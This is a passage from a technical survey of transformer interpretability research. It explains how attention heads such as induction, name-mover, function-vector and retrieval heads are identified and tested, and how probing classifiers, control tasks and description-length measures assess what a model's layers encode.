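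$$a_{ij}\, \|f(x_j)\| \cos\theta_j$$

This is the length of the token's term along the direction of the output. In the example, the values are 3 and −2, which sum to the output's length of 1. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the study found that the three factors vary separately. Tokens with large weights don't reliably have long vectors or vectors that point in the direction of the output.

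Some studies still report plain weights, though more cautiously than in 2019. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, the word's mention in the instruction received 1.1 percent of the attention when the model used it and 1.2 percent when the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.6 percent in both cases. The study treats attention weights as a routing signal, not as a measure of how the model uses the information. Its figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads that behave differently in the two cases.

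## Head functions tested by intervention in generative models

Better measures of a head's output still don't show what later layers do with it. From about 2021, researchers working on generative models investigated this by changing what a head did and recording how the model's prediction changed. Most of the roles they tested were steps in producing the next token, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a word or copying a name, rather than grammatical roles like those of the BERT heads that link objects to verbs.

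### Where a head looks and what it copies

To separate where a head looks from what it copies, Elhage and colleagues combine its four matrices into two products:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^\top, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$$

$$\text{head}(x_i) = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

They call $W_{QK}$ the query-key circuit and $W_{OV}$ the output-value circuit.

Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding feed-forward sublayers, so they studied small models without them. In a one-layer model of this kind, the vectors that enter a head are just embeddings, so one can multiply the matrices out into two tables, each with a row and a column for every vocabulary item. One table shows how strongly each token attends to each earlier token. The other shows how much the score of each possible next token rises when the head attends to a given token. With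 a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

The split explains a type of mistake. Suppose "in" and "at" both attend to an earlier "keep", and attention to "keep" raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". The head then helps predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but it also raises the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the second table doesn't depend on which token is attending. In 10 of the one-layer model's 12 heads, the effect was simpler, and attention to a token mainly made the same token more likely to come next.

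### An induction head, step by step

With two layers, a model can do something a single layer can't. Take the text *red fox ran red*, where the natural guess for the next token is "fox". To find it, a head at the second "red" has to look for a token that came after an earlier "red". But in the first layer, the vector for "fox" contains no information about its neighbour. Two heads in different layers solve this together:

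1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. It adds a vector to "fox" that encodes "preceded by red", and another to "ran" that encodes "preceded by fox".
2. An induction head in the second layer computes its keys from these added vectors and its queries from the current token. The query of the second "red" therefore matches the key of "fox". If this match scores 5 and the other three tokens score 0, "fox" gets 98 percent of the attention.
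3. The induction head's output-value circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the score of "fox" as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head changes the keys of another. Heads can also change the queries or the values of later heads. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token and has almost no effect, like the heads with attention sinks.

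The induction heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they don't depend on which words usually occur together. Their attention maps are easy to read but incomplete. The map shows that "red" attends to "fox", but not that this attention depends on another head in the layer below.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads produce most of the in-context learning in large models, where in-context learning means that predictions improve as a model processes more of a text. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the attended token's score.

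"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, measured in nats. Across 34 models, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 nats means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. In one-layer models, induction heads never formed and in-context learning stayed weak.

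The timing could have another explanation, which Olsson and colleagues discuss. This may be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, and induction heads may be only one result. To test their proposal more directly, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

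Here $\alpha$ is a learned number for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it to a share between 0 and 1. This change lets a single layer form an induction head without a previous-token head. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, and larger models developed it earlier than they did without it.

Removing induction heads from small models without feed-forward sublayers eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no such experiments for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they rated their evidence there as correlational. In a 40-layer model, they found heads that met the definition of an induction head on random tokens and also did something more abstract. One attended to the corresponding next word in another language. Another matched lines of text by category, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about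 65 percent of its attention on the correct positions. These examples make it plausible that induction heads also produce in-context learning in large models, but they don't show how much of it.

### Activation patching and the Mary and John circuit

Removing a head can show that a model depends on it, but not what information the head supplies. Activation patching gives more specific evidence. Researchers run the model on two texts, save an internal activation from one run, and insert it at the same place in the other. The rest of the model then computes as usual. If the texts differ only in the names they contain, any change in the output must come from information about those names in the patched activation.

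*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this method to trace how GPT-2 small completes sentences like *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*. The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model scored the right name above the other name in 99.3 percent of such sentences, and the average score difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely. The task is still a common benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 percent for the same model, probably because it requires the right name to outscore every other token, not just the other name.

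Wang and colleagues patched in activations from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. They also restricted each patch to particular paths, a method they call path patching. This separates a head's direct effect on the output, or on one later head, from effects that pass through other heads. They worked backwards from the output, finding first the heads that affect it directly and then the heads that affect those. The resulting circuit, a part of the network that does a particular task, has 26 heads in seven classes.

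| Class of head | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Adds information about "John" to "went" |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Second "John" | Makes the name movers attend less to "John" |
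| Name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Varies | Raises the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The three name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed many different names through each head's output-value circuit. More than 95 percent of the time, the name passed in was among the five tokens whose scores the circuit raised most, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

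The four S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. The position signal matters more. When the researchers patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with versions that contained a different position, the effect was at least 88 percent as large as that of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8 percent of that effect. So the induction heads here provide the location of a repeated word rather than copying the token they attend to, as their usual description would suggest.

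Removing all three name movers at once lowered the score difference by only 5 percent, far less than expected. Eight other heads, most of which had contributed little before, took over their role. Wang and colleagues suspect this backup behavior comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

To test the whole circuit, they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages over the sentences with unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87 percent of the score difference. This kind of replacement, called mean ablation, keeps information that is constant across the sentences, such as the fact that a name belongs in a certain place. The more common zero ablation sets the output to zero. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that zero ablation can produce activations that never occur in normal use.

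The 26-head circuit did worse on a stricter test, which showed that it does not fully explain the model. If it did, removing some of its heads would affect the circuit and the full model about equally. Randomly chosen sets of heads passed, but a search for sets that would fail found some for which the circuit and the full model differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original score difference.

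The circuit did help predict an error. Since the model detects which name is repeated, a second mention of "Mary" should lead to mistakes. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 percent of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, it did so only 0.4 percent of the time.

The researchers left the feed-forward sublayers intact when they tested the attention heads. Removing any one feed-forward sublayer except the first did little harm, but removing all of those after the first left the model unable to do the task.

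### Heads that carry a task

A prompt with a few examples, such as *hot: cold, up: down, big:*, is usually enough to make a generative model answer with an antonym. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched for heads that tell the rest of the model which task the examples demonstrate. They shuffled the answers, so that "hot" might go with "down", which leaves no consistent task to infer. Then they replaced one head's output at the last token with its average $\bar{h}$ over intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ recovered on the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$:

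$$\text{effect}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ h := \bar{h}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, a task's function vector is the sum of ten heads' average outputs on that task. These are the ten heads with the largest effect across many tasks. Adding the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way up the network can make the model do the task with no examples. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only the questions the model answers correctly when given ten intact examples.

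| Model | Shuffled examples, before and after adding the vector | No examples, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1%, 90.8% | 5.5%, 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5%, 90.7% | 6.7%, 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3%, 96.5% | 8.2%, 83.8% |

The vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase that introduces the meaning of a word, GPT-J produced the word's antonym 1.5 percent of the time without the vector and 55.2 percent with it. This is stronger evidence than removal provides, because the same vector had the predicted effect in a context it didn't come from. Adding it in the upper layers did much less, which suggests that later layers have to compute the answer because the vector doesn't contain it.

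Function vectors offered a second explanation of in-context learning, after induction heads, so Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They gave every head in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters an induction score and a function-vector score. The top 2 percent of heads by each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. The two scores were still related, since function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 percent of all heads.

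Earlier studies had drawn wrong conclusions because of this relation. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, the models did worse at learning tasks from examples. But in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. The design somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them by their effect on prompts with examples and tested them on such prompts, although mostly with different tasks.

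Yin and Steinhardt's results are partly consistent with those of Olsson and colleagues, who had used a different measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt also tracked heads during training and found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, while the reverse never happens. They suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex one.

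Later work has had mixed results with function vectors. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) tried them on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models but couldn't use them to get Gemma 3 to do tasks without examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) instead selects heads by how far their output on a task differs from their average output on general text. For one group of tasks, this method and the original one had only two of ten heads in common, but vectors from both sets were similarly effective, so neither can be the only set of heads that carries the task.

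### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that find facts in long documents. They hid a short sentence, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. A head copies a token if its largest attention weight falls on a token in the needle and the model then generates that same token. Its retrieval score is the share of the needle it copies:

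$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies. A head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and counted every head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. In each model they tested, about 3 to 6 percent of heads were retrieval heads, while 45 to 73 percent scored exactly zero.

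Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 percent of the total, cut every model's score on the needle test to below 50, while removing random heads lowered it much less. Without the strongest retrieval heads, the model often found only part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park where one should eat it. With more heads removed, it gave fluent but false answers. In such cases, the remaining retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, so they were acting as sinks.

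Removing retrieval heads from Mistral 7B lowered its F1 score on questions about recent news articles by 9.2 percent in one setting and 23.1 percent in another. It also damaged step-by-step reasoning, where a model has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps. It hardly affected performance on exam and mathematics questions that the model answered directly. This suggests that the damage was not a general loss of ability, which would have lowered those scores too.

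Wu and colleagues' definition is still used, for example in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), but it only detects literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that the definition can miss heads that find a relevant passage for the model to paraphrase or reason about. The paper also cites evidence that heads selected by copying in one domain don't transfer well to others.

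### A catalogue of roles

By late 2024, researchers had named dozens of types of head. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, collected them in a survey that covers only generative models and sets feed-forward sublayers aside in its main sections. They sort the heads into four stages, which they base on an analogy with human problem-solving:

- Knowledge recalling includes "memory heads", which retrieve facts the model learned in training, and "negative heads", which favour "no" in yes-or-no questions.
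- In-context identification includes retrieval heads, name movers and heads that join the pieces of a split word.
- Latent reasoning includes induction heads, function-vector heads and "successor heads", which turn an item such as a number into the next one in order.
- Expression preparation includes "amplification heads", which strengthen the signal for an answer the model has already selected, and "coherence heads", which keep the answer in the user's language.

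Most known types of attention head belong to the middle two stages. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the field's interest in how models use context, so this pattern may reflect what researchers looked for more than what heads do.

The stages are a way to organize the literature and have not been tested as a theory. The names for heads come from different models and from tests of very different strength, and one head could fit several of them. Some of the survey's combinations go beyond the evidence. Its account of the Mary and John task begins with "subject heads" and "relation heads" and ends with an "amplification head". Other studies found these three kinds of head on other tasks, and none is among the seven classes in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

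### What named heads do on ordinary text

Most of these studies identified a head using a single task. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) checked what such heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 do outside that task. HeadVis, a tool made at Anthropic, shows a head's attention across a large sample of ordinary text. It can also break an attention score or an output down into features, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to recognizable properties, such as "the current token ends a line".

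Researchers found one head with three unrelated behaviours. Earlier research had shown that it helps compute line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends from the second piece of a long word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret", and between the two tokens of a year, as from "776" to "1" in 1776. The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which supports treating them as distinct. The description of the third behaviour was slightly wrong, because the model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 this way, but when the researchers tried all of them in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

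Another head was labeled "answer selection" because it finds the correct option in multiple-choice questions. In ordinary text, none of the examples where it attended most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head seems to have a broader function: finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as a sentiment label or the name of the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single function, but they aren't sure because they don't have a description precise enough to test on new examples.

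The third case began with a head that attends between places and people. To find the head's rule, the paper used 185 purpose-written sentences that each list five cities and state that all are in one country, when one is actually foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own, compared with about 20 percent expected by chance. The paper calls this same-set suppression. It happens because, in the query-key circuit, a country's query vector points away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, and is nearly orthogonal to the keys of other cities (0.01).

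The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others had places from a single region with no odd one out. In one puzzling example, from a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the vector for "a", which is a case of K-composition. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they replaced it with each of 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. This fits the rule, but the reason could not have been found by looking at the tokens alone.

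Luger and colleagues conclude that single heads may be the wrong unit to study. One head can have several functions, and one function may be spread across several heads, although they know of no confirmed example of such spreading in a real language model. They say that researchers have better methods for separating mixed functions in feed-forward sublayers than in attention.

### Necessity, decodability, repair and transfer

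Researchers often assign a head a role after two or three kinds of evidence agree. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether such agreement is enough, using heads from Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The tasks were short problems in arithmetic, comparison, properties of digits, dates and times. Quirke distinguishes four properties:

- *Necessity:* removing the head damages the task more than other tasks.
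- *Decodability:* a simple classifier can identify the task from the head's output.
- *Same-prompt repair:* after removal, restoring the head's original output on the same prompt undoes the damage.
- *Cross-prompt transfer:* moving the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model do the first computation instead.

In Qwen, removing a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to time arithmetic problems by 1.875 nats, making it about 6.5 times less likely. The largest drop on any other type of task was 0.486 nats. Task information could also be read from the heads. Restoring the leading head's output on the prompt tokens repaired 82 percent of the damage from removing it, while restoring its output on the answer tokens repaired only 6 percent. By the usual standards, the leading head processes the request for time arithmetic.

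Quirke then patched the head's output from a prompt about adding times into a matched prompt about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, but it rose by 1.338 when the output came from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the receiving prompt. The patch had carried over a broad mixture of context, with no sign of a specific instruction to add. The head is in the first layer, where it can read little more than the words themselves, so it was perhaps an unlikely place for such an instruction.

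The study lists eight heads or sets of heads for which restoring the output on the prompt repaired most of the damage, but none passed the transfer test. In that test, the patches had almost no effect, worked in the wrong direction or did no more than the controls.

Quirke checked that the method can succeed, since a test that always fails is uninformative. In Qwen, a function vector raised the success rate on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt didn't specify what to do, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small transformer trained to add and subtract, the method overrode the instruction 94 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the strongest random control, but only in one of three training runs.

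Quirke acknowledges that these checks leave a gap. They moved vectors in the residual stream rather than the outputs of single heads, and no positive control shows that the method would detect an instruction carried by attention in a real model. The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task type, with 25 hand-written items per type. The study therefore shows that the first three properties don't imply the fourth, but it doesn't rule out that some head carries a portable instruction.

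### What a claim about a head needs

Stronger claims need more evidence. Showing that a head matters for a task requires removing it and comparing the effect with a control. Retrieval heads meet this standard because removing the same number of random heads does much less harm. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses the same kind of control for induction heads. Researchers should also remove heads in groups, because other heads can compensate for a missing one.

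"This head copies names" is a claim about mechanism, so it needs evidence about where the head attends, what its output-value circuit adds and whether that output affects the prediction directly. All three kinds of evidence exist for the name movers in GPT-2 small, on sentences built from 15 templates. Claiming that copying names is a head's general function also requires evidence from ordinary text, where the head may have other functions or a broader one. The description has to be precise enough that a test can show where it fails, as the one about years failed after 1986.

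The claim that a head signals which task the model should do is stronger still. Supporting it requires showing that the head's effect transfers to a new prompt, with controls for context and for the answer itself. Function vectors come closest to meeting this standard, but they are sums over the outputs of ten or more heads, and a different set of heads may work about as well.

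## How probing works and what a high score can show

Researchers test what an attention head does by removing or patching it. Most claims about lower and upper layers rest instead on probing, in which researchers test what information they can recover from the vectors a layer passes on. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups found that a high probing score, such as 97 percent accuracy at identifying parts of speech, does not necessarily show that a layer contains grammatical knowledge, and they developed tests to separate the possible explanations.

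### From frozen vectors to a score

A basic probing experiment has five steps:

1. Freeze a trained model, so that nothing in the later steps changes its parameters.
2. Run labelled sentences through the model and save the vector that leaves one chosen layer at each word. If the model splits a word into pieces, average their vectors.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. The simplest is linear, with a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ as its only parameters: $p(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$.
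4. Test the classifier on new sentences.
5. Repeat with a new classifier for every other layer, and compare the scores.

A linear probe that maps BERT-base vectors to the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank has about 34,600 parameters. For "pushed" in *Mary pushed John because he took her seat*, it receives one vector of 768 numbers and should output the tag for a past-tense verb.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and traces it to 2015 studies of fixed word vectors. Belinkov points out that a score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model, so an accuracy of 87.8, for example, means little by itself. Interpreting it requires a lower bound, such as the score of a probe on fixed word vectors or on a model with random weights, and an upper bound, such as human performance or the score of a system trained specifically for the task.

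### Edge probing

Tenney and colleagues designed one probe format for many kinds of linguistic label, which they call edge probing. Each example consists of a sentence, one or two spans of tokens, and a label. A span $[i, j)$ starts at token $i$ and stops just before token $j$. Counting from 0, the sentence about Mary and John gives examples like these:

| Task | First span | Second span | Label |
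|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | $[1,2)$ "pushed" | none | Past-tense verb |
| Constituent | $[6,8)$ "her seat" | none | Noun phrase |
| Dependency relation | $[0,1)$ "Mary" | $[1,2)$ "pushed" | Subject |
| Semantic role | $[1,2)$ "pushed" | $[2,3)$ "John" | Patient |
| Coreference | $[4,5)$ "he" | $[2,3)$ "John" | True |

The probe combines the vectors inside each span into one vector by a learned weighted average. It joins the resulting vectors and passes them to a small neural network, which gives a separate probability for each possible label. The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any information it uses about the words outside must already be in those vectors. But it is given the correct spans, so it only has to label the relation between "Mary" and "pushed", whereas a parser would first have to find that the two words are related.

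The F1 score on dependency labels rose from 80.1 with fixed word embeddings to 95.1 with BERT-base's vectors. Semantic roles rose from 75.4 to 91.3 and ordinary coreference from 74.9 to 90.2. On pronouns that can be resolved only from meaning, as in the sentence about characters and audiences, the score barely rose, from 54.3 to 54.9. BERT scored 96.7 on parts of speech, but fixed embeddings already reached 88.4. BERT's scores come from a learned mixture of all layers, so they don't show which layers contain the information.

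Tenney and colleagues also tested how much of the gain requires a trained model that reads the whole sentence. They used ELMo, a recurrent language model with two layers. A probe given only the fixed vectors of a word and the two words on each side closed 79 percent of the gap between the word-only probe and ELMo. An ELMo with random weights above its word vectors also beat the word-only probe, though training accounted for over 70 percent of ELMo's total gain. Much of the context that a probe detects is therefore local, and some of it is available without training the layers above the word vectors.

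### A parse tree as a set of distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole dependency trees. Their probe relies on the distance between two words in the tree, which is the number of links on the path between them. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) includes a proof that these distances determine everything about the tree except the direction of its links.

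The probe is a single matrix $B$, which maps each word's vector $h_i$ (written as a column) into a new space. The squared distance between two words in that space is

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Training chooses $B$ so that these values match the tree distances $d_T$ as closely as possible over all pairs of words in all training sentences:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \Big|$$

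where $|s|$ is the length of sentence $s$. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence.

Take *Mary took her seat*. "Mary" and "seat" both depend on "took", and "her" depends on "seat". "Mary" and "her" are therefore three links apart, by way of "took" and "seat". Suppose $B$ sends the four words to these points:

- "took" to $(0,0,0)$
- "Mary" to $(1,0,0)$
- "seat" to $(0,1,0)$
- "her" to $(0,1,1)$

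The squared distance is 1 for each of the three linked pairs, 2 between "Mary" and "seat" and between "took" and "her", and 3 between "Mary" and "her". All six values equal the tree distances. Squaring helps because each link can then have its own direction, perpendicular to the others. With ordinary distances, a verb with three dependents could not be placed exactly, because every two dependents would have to lie on opposite sides of the verb.

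A real probe only approximates the distances in the tree, so Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. If the probe predicts 0.9 for "took" and "seat", 1.1 for "her" and "seat", 1.2 for "Mary" and "took", and more than 1.5 for every other pair, the minimum spanning tree is correct. A rule that links each word to the next gets two of the three links right but joins "took" to "her". To recover the direction of the links, a second probe predicts each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its transformed vector. At the points above, the squared lengths are 0 for "took", 1 for "Mary" and "seat", and 2 for "her", which are the correct depths.

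The table shows the percentage of links that the distance probe recovered on the Penn Treebank, ignoring direction, and how often the depth probe found the root of the sentence.

| Vectors | Correct links | Correct root |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo, fixed word vectors only | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| ELMo with a random recurrent layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
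| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 90.1% |

The best layers are a little above the middle in both BERT models, which have 12 and 24 layers. The probe's trees are clearly better than the neighbour rule, which the trees from single attention heads hardly beat. Limiting the new space to 64 or 128 dimensions barely lowered the scores, so the tree takes up a small part of the vector.

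The structural probe supports a more specific claim than most probes do, because it specifies the geometric form in which the information is present. But as *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out, squared distances can't also represent the type and direction of each relation. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, cautions that researchers want to know whether a model has learned a phenomenon, but any probe can only show whether the model encodes it in a form that the probe can extract.

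### Memorizing words instead of reading grammar

A probe trained on nearly a million labelled words may learn the task itself. If the probe can easily identify the word "seat" from its vector, it can memorize that "seat" is usually a noun. A high score is then only weak evidence that the model represents grammar.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk with a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Seat" might count as a preposition in every sentence and "pushed" as a number. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. For dependency links, the control task gives each word a random rule that always attaches it to itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task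 minus its accuracy on the control task.

The probes tested on the first layer of ELMo were linear models and small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For links between words, the simplest probe was bilinear, which means it scores a pair of vectors with a single matrix.

| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
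| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency links, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Dependency links, two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

In part-of-speech tagging, the hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorize. Shrinking the layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to limit a probe, didn't reliably improve selectivity. The larger probes were more accurate at predicting dependency links, however, so some information about syntax may be present in a form that a bilinear probe misses.

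Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may not represent parts of speech better. It is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify the word and use it to predict the part of speech.

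*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* criticizes their control task. It argues that the best solution to the task is a lookup table, and that penalizing a probe for memorizing makes little sense when memorizing words is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech tags. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests indicated that it was the most selective. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Belinkov adds that the control suits properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for properties of whole sentences.

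### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that includes the effort needed to predict the labels. In their setup, Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.014 bits for 0.99.

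Bob needs the probe too, and there are two ways to count its cost. The variational code charges for the probe's parameters directly. The online code avoids sending them. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without any model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the portions are $D_1$ to $D_M$ and the first contains $n_1$ labels, the total is

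$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{m=2}^{M} \; \sum_{(h,\,y) \in D_m} \big(-\log_2 q_{m-1}(y \mid h)\big)$$

where $q_{m-1}$ is the probe trained on all the portions before $D_m$. If a few examples are enough to learn the pattern, most of the data is cheap to send and the code is short.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds ELMo's fixed word vectors.

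| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real and random tags | Online code length in kilobits, real and random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7%, 96.3% | 173, 302 |
| 1 | 97.5%, 91.9% | 96, 515 |
| 2 | 97.3%, 89.4% | 115, 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This is possible because a word's random tag never changes, while its real tag can depend on the sentence. The code length was still shorter for the real tags, because memorizing the random ones took far more data. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational code, which removes unneeded units during training, gave the same result. At layer 1, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept 55 and 35 of them for the real tags but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

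Code length also distinguishes trained models from untrained ones better than the score does. In another dataset, probes for parts of speech scored 97.8 percent on ELMo's first layer and 95.7 percent on a version with random weights, but the code lengths were 192 kilobits for the trained version and 294 for the random one.

Selectivity and code length rank ELMo's layers differently for parts of speech. Layer 2 has higher selectivity, but layer 1 has a shorter code length. The ranking by code length doesn't change with the random seed, whereas the ranking by accuracy does. Layer 2 is more selective only because random tags are harder to memorize from it. Selectivity is therefore a poor way to rank layers, though it is useful for spotting problems with a probe.

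### What "encodes" can mean

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* raises a more basic problem. Suppose that "how much a layer encodes about parts of speech" means mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the vectors reduces uncertainty about the tag $T$. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$ and nothing else, and processing data can lose information but never add any:

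$$I(T; S) \ge I\big(T; \text{BERT}(S)\big)$$

If no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so no information is lost either. BERT's vectors then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the plain text does. The same would be true of a BERT with random weights, as long as its vectors were all different.

Each layer computes its output from the one below, so an upper layer's vectors together can't contain more information than a lower layer's. A single word's vector can gain information through attention, but only from other words in the sentence. When a probe's score rises from one layer to the next, the information has moved between vectors or changed form.

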